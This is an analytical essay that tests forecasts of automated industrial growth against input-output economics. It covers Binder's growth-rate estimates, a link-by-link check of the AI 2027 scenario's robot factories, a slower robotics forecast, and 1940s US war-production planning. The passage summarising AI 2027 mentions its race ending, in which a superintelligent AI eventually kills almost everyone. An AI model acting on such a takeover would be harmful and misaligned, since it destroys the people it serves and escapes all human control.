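Binder's main estimate represents both poorer ores and the switch away from fossil fuels by doubling the equipment that mines and wells need, which gives a growth rate of 0.70 per year. That is close to his results for wind or for solar power without storage, neither of which could run factories around the clock. Nuclear power and solar with batteries come much closer to a dependable supply, but their growth rates are well below 0.70. An average lag of 0.29 years in the earlier lag formula reproduces his drop from 0.70 to 0.59, which gives a doubling time of 1.2 years. The same lag would lower the nuclear and battery cases to about 0.44 and 0.40, so doubling would take 1.6 to 1.7 years. A scenario that rules out large-scale fossil fuel use should start from those doubling times instead of 1.2 years.

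Even these estimates may be too fast for solar power. A reader objected that four hours of storage is far too little for reliable electricity, and Binder agreed, adding that batteries can be expensive. In his later essay for AI Frontiers, Binder puts the doubling time of an economy that gives up fossil fuels at "closer to two years than one".

### Choosing methods that suit robots

All these estimates assume the production methods of 2017, which firms chose when workers were expensive and interest rates were low. In the third part of the series, Binder asks how fast the economy could grow if it used other methods that exist now or existed in the past. His central estimate is a growth rate of between 1 and 2 per year, which means doubling every four to eight months.

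He is most confident about removing what exists only for human workers, such as offices, drivers' cabs and payroll departments. Removing these and setting construction lags separately for each industry brings the emergency rate to 0.88 per year. He then supposes that AI runs the average factory more like the best ones. In a typical industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. He counts only a third of that gap because the rest reflects prices, location and errors in the data.

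Binder also expects a fast-growing economy to build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. If output doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years will be a negligible part of the stock for most of its life, so it makes more sense to build a flimsier one and use the saved materials for other machines. Cheap robot labour would also favour methods that use more workers and less machinery. All four changes together give 1.28 to 1.41 per year. The evidence for the last two is weak. Binder uses rough limits for the engineering question of how flimsy a furnace or a press can be, and the data on swapping labour for machinery come from small changes in wages, not from a fall of more than 90%.

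Historical data support the idea that labour-saving methods slow this kind of growth. Binder found that the American economy's von Neumann growth rate, assuming free labour, has more than halved since 1947 because factories replaced workers with equipment. This seems to conflict with Jones and Tonetti, who attribute most past productivity growth to better capital. Both findings can be true if machines improved while firms used many more of them per unit of output.

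Binder then let a computer pick the cheapest method for each of up to 97 goods from the tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. Using only the goods he could compare in physical units, and dropping what exists for human workers, he got 1.12 per year. Using all 97, with better management and cheaper equipment as well, he got 1.69 to 1.84. The higher figures depend on comparing goods by their inflation-adjusted value, which is risky for machinery that has changed a lot in 70 years. He also didn't repeat his depletion estimates for the new mix of methods. For these reasons, 1.12 is the better figure to use as a fast case.

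### Why the first doubling is slow

An economy reaches the von Neumann growth rate only when its industries are in the right proportions, and today's are not. These are some of the differences in Binder's first post:

| Industry | Share of US output today | Share in the fastest-growing economy |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
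| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |

The two-industry economy grows much more slowly when its proportions are wrong. Suppose it makes 10 machines and 30 units of energy a year, and households use 24 of those units. The two industries use up the other 6 units of energy and 7 of the machines. That leaves 3 machines a year to add to the 65 already in place, so equipment grows by less than 5% a year, even though the same recipes allow 71%.

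If households keep using 24 units of energy and every spare machine goes into new equipment, machine output follows

machines per year = 6.4 + 3.6 × e^(0.714t)

Only the second part grows, and it starts at just over a third of the total. Machine output doubles in 1.9 years. Energy output takes 4.6 years to double because most of it goes to households at first, so industrial use has to grow sixfold to double the total. After that, industry uses most of the energy, so the second doubling takes only 1.5 years.

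Binder's transition model does this for 71 industries, because solving it for the full 398 would take too long. An imaginary planner decides at every moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and where to put new equipment. No industry can produce more than its capacity, and current output has to cover the inputs used up in production, the replacement of worn-out equipment, investment, and consumption, which stays at today's level. The planner tries to end up with as much output as possible in the fastest-growing proportions. The exact goal makes little difference because, by the turnpike theorem, the best route to almost any target, with enough time, is to move to the fastest-growing proportions first and switch to the target at the end, as a driver takes a motorway for most of a long journey.

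The invented economy comes out close to his results for energy, although this is partly luck:

| Case | First doubling of energy output (years) | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented two-industry economy | 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Binder: free labour, current use of equipment | 4.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Binder: robots and computing cost money, current use | 4.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Binder: the same costs, emergency use | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

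In his model, the output of machinery and primary metals doubles within months, because the economy makes so little of them today that a modest shift of resources is enough. Energy output is the slowest to double. Energy is already a large industry and its customers need most of what it makes, so the planner can't redirect much. Power stations and grids also need about $7.60 of equipment for every dollar of yearly output.

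Scrapping old buildings and machines would bring the first doubling forward by a few months at most. Postponing purchases of cars and appliances would also help little, because durable goods are less than 2% of consumption.

Construction lags and consumption add more time. The table shows Binder's results for emergency use, with the same lag for every industry and a fixed share of national income going to investment. If that share would push consumption below today's level, the model reduces investment.

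| Share invested | Construction lag | First doubling of energy output (years) | Second doubling (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 6 months | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1 year | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| 30% | None | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 6 months | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| 30% | 1 year | 6.7 | More than 3.3 |

Binder considers four to five years the most plausible range for the first doubling. The lag affects the first doubling more than the steady growth rate, because most of the expansion can't begin until the economy has the equipment that makes other equipment. Consumption can't rise immediately either, because several industries already sell their entire surplus to consumers. The model has no solution if consumption must grow from the start, so Binder has to delay that growth by a year.

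Four to five years may still be too short, because these cases all assume emergency use from the first day. Running every factory through the night takes more workers, and with almost no robots at the start, people would have to fill those shifts. Binder expects higher prices to bring idle factories back into use, and perhaps to draw more people into factory work while the boom lasts. But if equipment at first ran only as much as it does now, the first doubling would take 4.3 years even without lags or extra consumption. Adding the delay that a six-month lag causes in the table would bring it to about six years.

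The model also starts with a complete set of working automation technology and investors who know exactly what to build. Real investors would lose time while they learned, which would lengthen the transition. The model also leaves out any earlier move towards robots and machine tools. Industry will probably have gone some way in that direction before full automation arrives, which would shorten the transition.

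In the transition model, under emergency use and without lags, the number of robots in service passes 20 million around year four and reaches hundreds of millions by year eight. If a stock of 20 million is doubling every year, factories must be making at least 14 million robots a year. If the stock doubled once more, it would reach roughly 40 million by year five. The invented claim at the start has about 100 million robots after five years, which is more than even this favourable case would produce.

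The time it takes to double output depends only weakly on the size of the initial investment. In Binder's simpler model of a robot sector that reinvests everything it makes, total output doubles in about five years if investors divert 13% of national output into the sector each year, and in about twelve years if they divert 0.1%.

### Where the tables could mislead

A table of dollar values treats everything in a category as interchangeable. Binder models his robot industry as a blend of 40% machinery, 30% electronics, 20% motor vehicles and 10% electrical equipment, with gearboxes counted as machinery. Making 14 million robots a year, each with six planetary reducers (a type of gearbox), would take 84 million reducers, 28 times the present supply. A shortage of reducers can't appear in the model, because the planner can turn any machinery output into reducers.

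The equipment data are less detailed than the industry list, because the official figures for capital cover only about 70 groups of industries. Binder gives each of the 398 detailed industries the average for its group. A chip plant therefore counts as needing the same equipment per dollar of output as the rest of the electronics industry, although it almost certainly needs far more.

This can matter far more in the early years than in a long-run estimate. Suppose that 2% of the machines in the invented economy are of a special kind that takes 20 times the usual equipment to make. If the table ignores this difference, the growth rate is 0.71. If it counts the special machines correctly, the rate is 0.61 and doubling takes 1.13 years instead of 0.97. That is a modest error for a long-run estimate, and a group average would avoid it entirely as long as the proportion of special machines stayed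 the same. But if the makers of the special machines can expand by only 30% a year and no other machines can replace them, the whole economy can expand by only 30% a year once it has used up any spare supply.

Binder thinks it should be easy to separate chips, the case he conceded earlier, from the rest of their industry. That is probably true for the long-run growth rate. But modeling the transition also requires a realistic limit on how fast each narrow industry can expand, and the tables don't include one.

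Binder's growth-rate calculation also leaves out foreign trade, so it treats every import as something American industry makes with the methods in the table. In the terms of the earlier discussion of closure, it assumes that the economy supplies 100% of its own parts. The United States actually buys its EUV lithography machines from the Netherlands and most of its processed rare earths from China. Binder's transition model is more realistic because it keeps net trade at its present level, but any additional supply still has to come from domestic plants, some of which don't exist. The world as a whole does supply all its own parts, so the growth rate fits a global scenario better than a national one.

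The age of the data is a smaller problem. The von Neumann growth rate roughly halved over 70 years, a fall of about 1% a year, so growth might be about a tenth slower with the methods of 2026 than with those of 2017, which is well within the other uncertainties.

Errors in the calculation itself are harder for outsiders to rule out. Binder published the series as forum posts and lowered his growth rates in May 2026 after revising the costs of robots and computing. He writes that the appendices, which contain the equations and data choices, are less polished than the main text and that AI systems helped heavily with them. The tables are public, so another economist could repeat the calculation.

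The assumption of full automation matters more than any of these. In the interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), Binder argues that economists who expect slow growth are really predicting that full automation won't happen. He says that once it does, no combination of scarce resources and construction lags can bring growth back down to a few percent. The person who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is.

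His own figures support this, though by a smaller margin than the headline suggests. If equipment is used only as much as today, and robots and computing are ten times as expensive, the growth rate is 0.33 per year. Adjusting for mining costs and lags as in his main case lowers it to about 0.27, and applying his consumption formula lowers it to 0.11, at which industry doubles about every six years. That is still several times as fast as a rich country grows today, but too slow for a scenario in which industry doubles every year.

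Binder also expects AI adoption to take time, but calls a few years of delay "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty about whether AI that can do all human work arrives in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable if the question is whether rapid growth will ever happen. In a scenario with dates, though, a three-year delay matters because it is more than half the time the first doubling takes. All his transition estimates also count time only from when machines can do every job.

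## A published scenario checked step by step

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025) is a useful scenario to check because it gives dates and some numbers for its robots. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain develops AI that surpasses humans at every task by about the end of 2027. The story then splits into a "race" ending, in which the company presses on and the AI eventually kills almost everyone, and a "slowdown" ending, in which the company goes back to a safer design. In both endings, the United States and China build robots in special economic zones, where AI plans production and governments waive most regulation.

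These are the claims with dates:

| Date | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| February 2028 | – | Both countries announce zones, and OpenBrain starts converting car plants |
| May 2028 | – | Factories in the zones are running |
| Mid-2028 | AI spreads through the economy, and both countries create zones | Forecast date for a million robots a month |
| End of 2028 | A million new robots a month | – |
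| Late 2029 | Zones are overcrowded, and more open around the world | Robots are commonplace during the year |
| Early 2030 | Robots and factories fill all the zones and "large parts of the ocean" | – |
| By 2035 | Trillions of tons of planetary material are in space | – |

In the slowdown ending, robot production is projected to reach a million a month in mid-2028, half a year earlier than in the race ending, even though AI becomes superintelligent later. Kokotajlo and colleagues never report whether the factories met that projection, so the check below uses the end of 2028.

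For growth, they write that the zones would double in about a year if they supplied themselves, and faster because they trade with the human economy. A note adds that economic growth accelerates by about 1.5 orders of magnitude over a few years, from a doubling every 20 years. That gives

20 years ÷ 10^1.5 ≈ 0.63 years, or 7.6 months

which fits the main text.

### Links without numbers

Making a million robots a month requires assembly plants, workers, precision parts, chips, metal and power. There is also an equipment loop, because the robots help build the next factories. The scenario gives quantities only for the assembly plants. Its research supplements cover timelines, takeoff, computing, AI goals and security. For the robot economy, Kokotajlo and colleagues refer readers to Forethought's work, which they say they basically agree with.

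They also leave open what the million robots are. The projection in the slowdown ending covers humanoids, autonomous vehicles and specialised assembly-line equipment, and Kokotajlo and colleagues say in a note that many of the machines don't move and are machine tools. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made 33 million wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners, and 16 million drones in 2025, or about 4 million robots a month. A million more a month could therefore be a modest addition or an enormous one, depending on the mix of machines.

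### Whether the plants could open in time

In the slowdown ending, the first conversions start in February 2028 and the factories are working by May, three months later. Converting an American car plant normally takes six to ten months, which would put the first robots between August and December. In the race ending, production reaches a million robots a month about six months after the zones are created. The fastest Chinese builders need that long to open one plant, and its production then still has to ramp up.

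Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that this conversion is faster than anything in history. They put it at about five times the speed of past conversions, which they call a reasonable but very uncertain guess. They argue that superintelligent AIs would run the process from top to bottom, telling each worker by phone which piece to install where, while other copies tracked every supplier's deliveries. The note also cites Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the usual time. They take this claim "with a massive grain of salt", and say they would otherwise have projected much faster growth.

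At five times the usual speed, a nine-month conversion takes 1.8 months, and the dates in both endings are possible. But better planning shortens only some of the work:

new time = time that AI can't shorten + (remaining time ÷ speed-up)

If, to use an invented figure, three of the nine months went on work that can't be sped up, the conversion could be only three times as fast, even with instant planning. That would still be enough to meet the May 2028 date. For the conversion to be five times as fast, that work could take no more than 1.8 months.

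The data-centre example is weak support for the rest of the chain. Musk's team was installing computers that suppliers had already made, so its speed is little evidence of how quickly the suppliers could have made more. An AI can find every spare gearbox in the world by phoning gear makers, but if there are too few, somebody has to build and install more grinding machines.

Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's co-authors, writes in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that sceptics expect some bottlenecks, such as limited computing power, to slow AI progress, and others, such as factory build times and regulation, to slow automation. He presents the scenario as an objection to the first claim, which may explain why it covers AI research in so much more detail than factories.

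### A million robots a month

OpenBrain buys a tenth of America's car plants. The country makes about a million cars a month, so those plants would make 100,000 robots a month if they built one robot in place of each car. One robot per car is reasonable for floor space, since Denain and Rivière's densities for car and humanoid plants are almost the same. Money shouldn't be an obstacle either, since OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion in the story and half a per cent of that is $50 billion.

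If car plants could make one robot in place of each car, making a million robots a month would take as much capacity as the entire American car industry has, or about 13% of the world's. The United States and China together could probably supply that capacity, but Kokotajlo and colleagues don't explain where the other nine-tenths of the plants come from.

Weight gives a very different answer. If a tenth of American car plants converted at the rate that Benjamin Todd assumed in his article for 80,000 Hours, with half the weight lost, they would make

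100,000 cars × 1,500 kg × 0.5 ÷ 80 kg ≈ 940,000 robots a month

This would supply almost the whole million. One robot per car is the safer assumption, because an assembly line's output depends more on how many operations each product needs than on the product's weight.

Staffing the plants looks feasible. Scaling up Agility Robotics' planned staffing by floor area gives about 950,000 workers to build 12 million robots a year. In the scenario, American unemployment has risen by 1% by October 2027. If that means one percentage point, roughly 1.7 million more people are unemployed, and the scenario describes large numbers of displaced workers moving to the zones for high pay.

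Precision parts are harder to judge because the number needed depends on how many of the robots are humanoids. The table uses six planetary reducers per humanoid and current world output of 3 million reducers.

| Humanoids' share of the million | Humanoids a year | Reducers needed a year | Multiple of present output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 million | 72 million | 24 |
| 25% | 3 million | 18 million | 6 |
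| 10% | 1.2 million | 7.2 million | 2.4 |
| 4% | 500,000 | 3 million | 1 |

Denain and Rivière consider a doubling of reducer output by 2028 a reasonable lower bound. The doubled output would be enough for 8% of the scenario's robots to be humanoids if no one else bought reducers. Their figure of a 10- to 30-fold increase after a demand shock is for 2030. The scenario's robots therefore have to be mostly vehicles and fixed machines, unless gear makers also expand several times faster than usual. Fixed machines may contain precision gears too, so gears could run short even if few of the robots are humanoids.

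Kokotajlo and colleagues give no figure for the robots' chips. Each robot carries a small AI that can manage simple jobs, and larger AIs in data centres control it when it is online. The scenario's only dated claim about chip plants comes from the slowdown ending, where a treaty in July 2028 requires both countries to replace their AI chips with tamper-evident ones. The plants are converting in August, and by October the new chips are a "significant minority" of the total. An advanced chip takes about 90 days to make today, so production that began in early August would deliver nothing until about the end of October. The October date is feasible if AI cuts the cycle to 30 days, as Binder assumes it could. Even then, plants making treaty chips might have less capacity for robot chips in the months when robot production rises steeply in the scenario.

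### What the zones take from the human economy

The zones don't need to produce all their own inputs at first. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect trade to help the zones enormously in the early years, when there is plenty in the human economy to buy or cannibalise.

There is clearly enough metal for this. Twelve million robots of 80 kg weigh about a million tonnes, less than 1% of the weight of the cars the world makes each year. If every robot weighed as much as a car, the total would be 18 million tonnes, or 13%. The new factories would need metal too, but the scenario has no figure for how much construction happens in the zones.

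Powering the robots is also a small problem. If the zones ramp up steadily in the second half of 2028, they make about 3 million robots by the end of the year. At a doubling time between 7.6 months and a year, they add 17 to 22 million in 2029. At Binder's figure of a kilowatt each, 25 million robots would draw 25 gigawatts, under 2% of the American generating capacity that the scenario gives for 2026. The factories and refineries would use more power than the robots, but Kokotajlo and colleagues give no number for them.

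They do consider raw materials for the later years. By the time the robot economy outgrows human mines, they expect superintelligent AIs to have found new deposits, invented better ways to process ore and built robots that strip-mine the seabed. They give no date or build time for any of these, so nobody can place them on a critical path.

### How fast the zones grow

The main defence of the one-year doubling time is a calculation about Tesla's Shanghai plant. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate the plant's weight from the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor. At the same weight per square foot, the 4.5-million-square-foot plant would weigh about 590,000 tons, though they think it weighs less. It makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons, so it produces its own weight in cars in under five months.

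But the plant mostly assembles what other factories send it. To test the whole chain, a checker would have to add the weight of the steel mills, battery plants, mines and power stations behind those cars. If all this weighed more than about 900,000 tons, or 1.5 times as much as the car plant, the chain would take more than a year to produce its own weight. It probably does weigh more. A ton of cars is also much easier to make than a ton of machine tools.

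The estimate of a year is still reasonable, because it is close to Forethought's and Binder's. Forethought's agreement adds little support, since Kokotajlo and colleagues already rely on its work. Binder's calculation is more independent, but in his transition model the number of robots passes 20 million only around year four. *AI 2027* has that many by about the end of 2029, two years after its AI surpasses humans. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, because the scenario's robots include fixed machines.

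Converting factories can raise output much faster than any of these rates. If the first plants in the slowdown ending reach 100,000 robots a month in mid-April 2028, and total output reaches a million a month at the end of June, output would double about every 23 days. This is consistent with a doubling time of a year because the builders are redirecting existing equipment. Once they run out of suitable plants, growth has to fall back to the rate at which the system can make new plants.

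The race ending goes wrong at about this point. The roughly 14 months between the end of 2028 and early 2030 are enough for output to grow 3.6-fold at a doubling time of 7.6 months. The zones would then be making about 43 million robots a year. At Denain and Rivière's density, the assembly plants would cover about 45 square kilometres, less than Manhattan. The rest of the zones' industry would take up far more room, but not enough to fill large parts of the ocean. Even if the zones produced a generous $5 trillion of goods a year at the end of 2028, they would be producing $18 trillion by early 2030. That is less than a fifth of what the world economy produces today without having filled even the land.

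Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a kind of artificial algae that doubles twice a day and could fill an ocean. They present it as a distant possibility and calculate that it would grow about four orders of magnitude faster than today's economy. Growth in their scenario rises by 1.5 orders of magnitude, a figure that would be wrong if the algae arrived by 2030.

The claim about 2035 is easier to reconcile. If robot production starts at a million tonnes a year at the end of 2028 and doubles every 3.2 months, total output could reach 2 trillion tonnes by the start of 2035. That is faster than the rate for 2029, but Kokotajlo and colleagues expect growth to keep accelerating, perhaps to a doubling every few weeks. They give no testable rate for the early 2030s.

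The verdicts for each link are:

| Link | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Money to buy car plants | Consistent |
| Factories running by May 2028 | Inconsistent at normal speeds, consistent with the assumed speed-up |
| 100,000 robots a month from a tenth of US car plants | Consistent for floor space |
| Plants for the other 900,000 | Undetermined: no source given |
| Workers | Consistent |
| Precision parts | Undetermined: no share of humanoids given |
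| Chips for the robots | Undetermined: no number given |
| Metal and power for the robots themselves | Consistent until 2030 |
| Metal and power for new factories | Undetermined: no number given |
| Doubling in a year or less | Undetermined: depends on how much the zones can buy from outside |
| Zones and large parts of the ocean full by early 2030 | Inconsistent with the stated growth |
| Trillions of tons in space by 2035 | Undetermined: no growth rate given after 2029 |

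### Comparison with other estimates

Denain and Rivière's forecast is unusually easy to compare, because their imagined surge in demand comes at the end of 2027, about when the scenario's AI surpasses humans. Three years later, at the end of 2030, they expect these rates of humanoid production:

| Humanoids a year | Denain and Rivière's judgement |
|---|---|
| 1.5–3 million | Clearly achievable |
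| 5–10 million | Plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and several waves of factories open on time |
| Above 15 million | Only if things go unusually well, probably with simple designs |

If all the scenario's robots were humanoids, production would exceed the plausible range two years before the date that range applies to. If only a tenth were, production would be 1.2 million a year, slightly below the range but two years ahead of it. On Denain and Rivière's trend, humanoid production at the end of 2028 would be about 500,000 a year, or 42,000 a month.

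These figures can't refute *AI 2027* by themselves, because Denain and Rivière assumed human managers and mostly set aside robots that build robots. If superintelligent planners made every step five times as fast, three years of expansion would take about seven months and reach their plausible range in August 2028. The disagreement is then about whether the fivefold speed-up applies to gear makers and their machinery suppliers as well as to assembly plants, and nobody has direct evidence about that.

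Todd arrived at a similar speed-up by guesswork. He estimated that car plants might make a billion robots a year, but also considered what would happen if companies couldn't use those plants. Tesla more than doubled its car output in many of its years. At one doubling a year, going from 10,000 robots to a billion takes about 17 years. Todd guessed that superintelligence could make this 2 to 10 times faster, cutting it to between 1.7 and 8.3 years. On Denain and Rivière's trend, humanoid output is 200,000 a year at the end of 2027. Reaching 12 million by the end of 2028 would take 5.9 doublings in one year, about six times Tesla's pace and within the range Todd guessed.

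A reader of the same article objected that the factory is rarely the bottleneck. The reader said that car plants are surrounded by rings of suppliers, so whole regions end up serving one industry, and that a shortage of memory chips can close a plant. Cars are also relatively simple and tolerate errors, whereas precise machines with many joints are still largely hand-built and need careful calibration. The reader expected the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years.

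The point about suppliers is right, and it also applies to OpenBrain's car plants. The 20-year figure looks too pessimistic, since manufacturers shipped some 20,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026. Calibration should be manageable. If each robot spent eight hours on a test stand (an invented figure), calibrating 12 million robots a year would take about 11,000 stands running day and night.

### What Kokotajlo and colleagues have changed

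The website and an earlier PDF of *AI 2027* give the same robot figures, but the number of superhuman AI researchers in April 2028 is almost a million in the PDF and almost half a million on the website. The website's note defending fast factory conversion still relies on "almost a million superintelligences". Halving that number probably makes little difference, because the conversion has to wait for machinery.

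In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the scenario explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. An update from their research group, the AI Futures Project, brought Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has reached that point when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI. In the scenario, AI does most of a research engineer's job at the start of 2027, more than a year before that median. If everything afterwards took as long as it does in the scenario, production of a million robots a month would be delayed until about the first half of 2030.

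The group's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), the scenario would still involve "economic growth roughly doubling every year". The phrase could mean that the economy doubles each year or that its growth rate does. On the first reading, the economy would grow about a thousandfold in a decade. On the second, a growth rate that started at 3% would take five years to reach 96%. The first reading is probably intended, and it is a bolder claim than the one in *AI 2027*, where a one-year doubling applies only to the zones.

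### Checking a slower scenario

The same arithmetic can test a forecast that sounds slow. *Android Dreams*, an essay about the next 20 years of robotics by someone who worked on AI for Tesla's Optimus, predicts that remote control by people will work for narrow jobs such as sorting packages but will be a dead end for general ones. The author's summary, quoted in *Research Notes*, predicts "EGI", a general intelligence for robots, by 2031 and "more robots than humans by 2045".

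If "robots" means humanoids, the forecast requires fast growth. Manufacturers had built roughly 20,000 humanoids by the end of 2025, and there may be about 9.5 billion people in 2045. Matching that population would take 18.9 doublings in 20 years, or one every 12.7 months. That is close to the doubling time *AI 2027* gives for self-sufficient zones, and manufacturers would have to sustain it for two decades. If 10 million humanoids were in service by the end of 2030, a doubling time of 18 months would be enough from then on.

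Binder's transition model suggests that 2045 leaves little room for delay. In his case with emergency use and no construction lags, hundreds of millions of robots are in service eight years after machines can do every job. If those eight years begin at the start of 2031 and end with, for example, 300 million robots, annual doubling would take the total past 9.5 billion around the start of 2044. Realistic lags would use up the remaining time, although robots built before 2031 would offset some of the delay.

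Counting every kind of robot reverses the conclusion. Denain and Rivière's extrapolations add up to about a billion robots in 2031, nearly 60% of them wheeled machines such as vacuum cleaners. If that is the number in existence, it has to double only every 4.3 years to reach 9.5 billion by 2045. Robot production has recently doubled about every three years on average, and at that pace robots would outnumber people by about 2041 without any general intelligence. The date would be later after subtracting robots that wear out, since few vacuum cleaners last ten years.

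## How such checks compare with real build-outs

Nobody can yet compare a check of *AI 2027*'s factories with what actually happened, but economists have made similar checks of build-outs that are now over. In one of the largest, in 1942, US government economists worked out whether the country could produce everything its armed forces wanted.

### The feasibility dispute of 1942

The War Production Board, the civilian agency that oversaw war production, had a small Planning Committee under the economist Robert Nathan. Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national income statistics, headed its research section. The Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946) record that Nathan brought a paper called "Feasibility of the Victory Program" to the first meeting, in February 1942. The paper converted the munitions goals into dollars, raw materials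 and workers, and compared them with what the whole economy could supply. In dollars, the result was:

| | 1942 | 1943 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected national income | $105–110 billion | About $125 billion |
| Feasible munitions and war construction | $40 billion | $60 billion |
| Military pay and subsistence | $7 billion | $10 billion |
| War's share of national income | 43–45% | 56% |

Checking a scenario against a ceiling for the whole economy also exposes double counting, such as when the same steel is assigned to both a tank plant and a shipyard.

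The government's goals required spending $140–150 billion by September 1943. Spending at the feasible rates would total about $85 billion over 1942 and the first nine months of 1943. The plans for 1942 alone outgrew the limit within weeks. In December 1941, scheduled munitions and the remaining needs of an army of 3.6 million men came to $35 billion. By February, larger programmes for ships, new plants and aid to allies had raised the total to $47 billion. Donald Nelson, the Board's chairman, decided to aim for the higher figure anyway.

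One committee member, Thomas Blaisdell, wanted the government to set its goals as rates of production (a flow) instead of grand totals (a stock). The committee also asked whether there would be enough ships to carry the weapons, since tanks that couldn't be shipped would be no use overseas. In the First World War, each American soldier sent abroad had needed 7.9 tons of cargo space for equipment and supplies. General Brehon Somervell of the War Department assumed at least 10 tons this time, or 10 million tons for a million soldiers.

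Somervell became one of the economists' main opponents. According to the Hoover Institution's *Jim Lacey. Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, a review of Lacey's history of the dispute, he and the heads of military procurement argued with Nathan, Kuznets and their colleague Stacy May over whether industry could equip an invasion in 1943. HistoryNet describes the dispute as mainly a struggle for control. The services signed contracts for far more than manufacturers could make with the available materials, and manufacturers exaggerated their needs to get a larger share. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, compared them to "hungry dogs quarreling over a very inadequate bone". In May 1942, Somervell proposed changing who controlled production, which might have distributed the metal better but wouldn't have increased the supply.

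The shortages did occur. A textbook account quoted in *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) describes assembly lines stopping that summer and a cut in the shipbuilding programme in July for lack of steel plate, valves, turbines and engines. The military eventually accepted lower production goals. *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (Edelstein, 2001) counts the decision that followed the dispute among those that determined the size of the American forces.

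The Board later put munitions output at $31.6 billion in 1942 and $56.4 billion in 1943. At the peak, in late 1943 and early 1944, the United States was making almost as many munitions as all its allies and enemies combined, according to Gropman's *Industrial Mobilization*. The Board's totals can't be compared directly with the committee's ceilings, because they leave out construction and use later prices. If we ignore the price difference, construction would have had to add $8.4 billion in 1942 and $3.6 billion in 1943 to reach the ceilings. The committee's estimate was therefore roughly right. It is harder to judge from these figures whether industry could have reached $47 billion in 1942, and because the goals were cut, nobody can know how the original programme for 1943 would have turned out.

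### How the government rationed the scarcest metals

Even with lower goals, the government still had to decide which factories would get the metal. It had first tried ranking contracts, so that a factory had to finish work rated A-1 before work rated A-2. But officials had good reason to give every contract they handled an A-1, and contractors could pass their ratings on to suppliers. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten grades, and later it added higher ones. The ratings determined which orders were filled first, but they didn't keep total orders within the available supply.

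The Controlled Materials Plan, which the Board announced in November 1942, rationed quantities instead. Landon-Lane and Rockoff describe how it worked:

1. Seven agencies, including the War Department, the navy and the office for civilian supplies, told the Board how much steel, copper and aluminium they needed.
2. The Board compared these requests with the expected supply and gave each agency a monthly allotment.
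3. Each agency cut its programmes to fit and divided its allotment among its main contractors.
4. The contractors passed numbered allotments on to their own suppliers, who used them like ration tickets to buy metal from the mills.

The Board expected rationing three metals to reduce demand for everything else, since an agency with less steel would also need fewer engines and workers. In one quarter, the agencies asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel, 27.5% more than the expected supply. The Board allotted them 16.9 million, still about 10% more than the expected supply, possibly to keep pressure on the mills.

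Landon-Lane and Rockoff concluded from monthly figures that the plan was not responsible for the success of American war production. Many historians have credited it, including the most influential of them, Eliot Janeway, who pointed out that munitions output nearly doubled between 1942 and 1943. But the plan became compulsory only in July 1943, when output was already at 86% of its wartime peak. By then metal was no longer very scarce. In the first quarter of compulsory rationing, the agencies passed on only 93% of their carbon steel allotments to contractors. Copper production peaked in June 1943, aluminium in October and steel in March 1944. Each then fell because orders fell, while the mills still had spare capacity.

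Landon-Lane and Rockoff suggest that munitions were slow to arrive simply because plants take time to build. Their dates make it very unlikely that the plan caused the surge. The dates are weaker evidence that the plan had no effect, because the agencies knew about it from November 1942 and may have trimmed their orders before it began. Either way, the worst metal shortages of 1942 had largely disappeared about a year later.

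### Leontief's steel forecast

In his essay for AI Frontiers, Binder cites another American forecast in support of input-output tables. He writes that in 1945 Leontief projected the country's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. Kohli (2001), in *The Leontief-BLS partnership*, attributes the study to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which had hired Leontief and built a table for 1939 with him.

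Economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics forecast how much steel would be needed in 1950. They assumed full employment, estimated what people, businesses and government would buy, and used an input-output table to trace those purchases back to steel. *Input-Output Economics* (Leontief, 1951) reports that the calculation gave an "absolute minimum" of 98 million tons of ingots. The mills produced 96.8 million, 1.2% less. Many people in 1945 had expected the mills to stand partly idle after the war, because tanks and battleships had used so much of their output, but the table showed that cars and buildings also took a lot of steel.

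The close match was partly luck. Leontief adds that the mills were running at full capacity, so 96.8 million tons was the most they could make, and buyers may have wanted more. The forecast would have looked just as accurate if buyers had wanted 110 million tons.

The Bureau's published projections for 1950, which appeared in 1947 and also used the 1939 table, provide a better test. Barnett (1954), in *Specific Industry Output Projections*, compared them with what happened and with simple regressions, which projected each industry's output from its past relationship with national output and time. The Bureau had worked out one version for an economy led by consumption and another for one led by investment. Both assumed too much growth, since national output rose 67% from 1939 to 1950 instead of 79% or 86%. For iron and steel, which Barnett's tables call ferrous metals, the results were:

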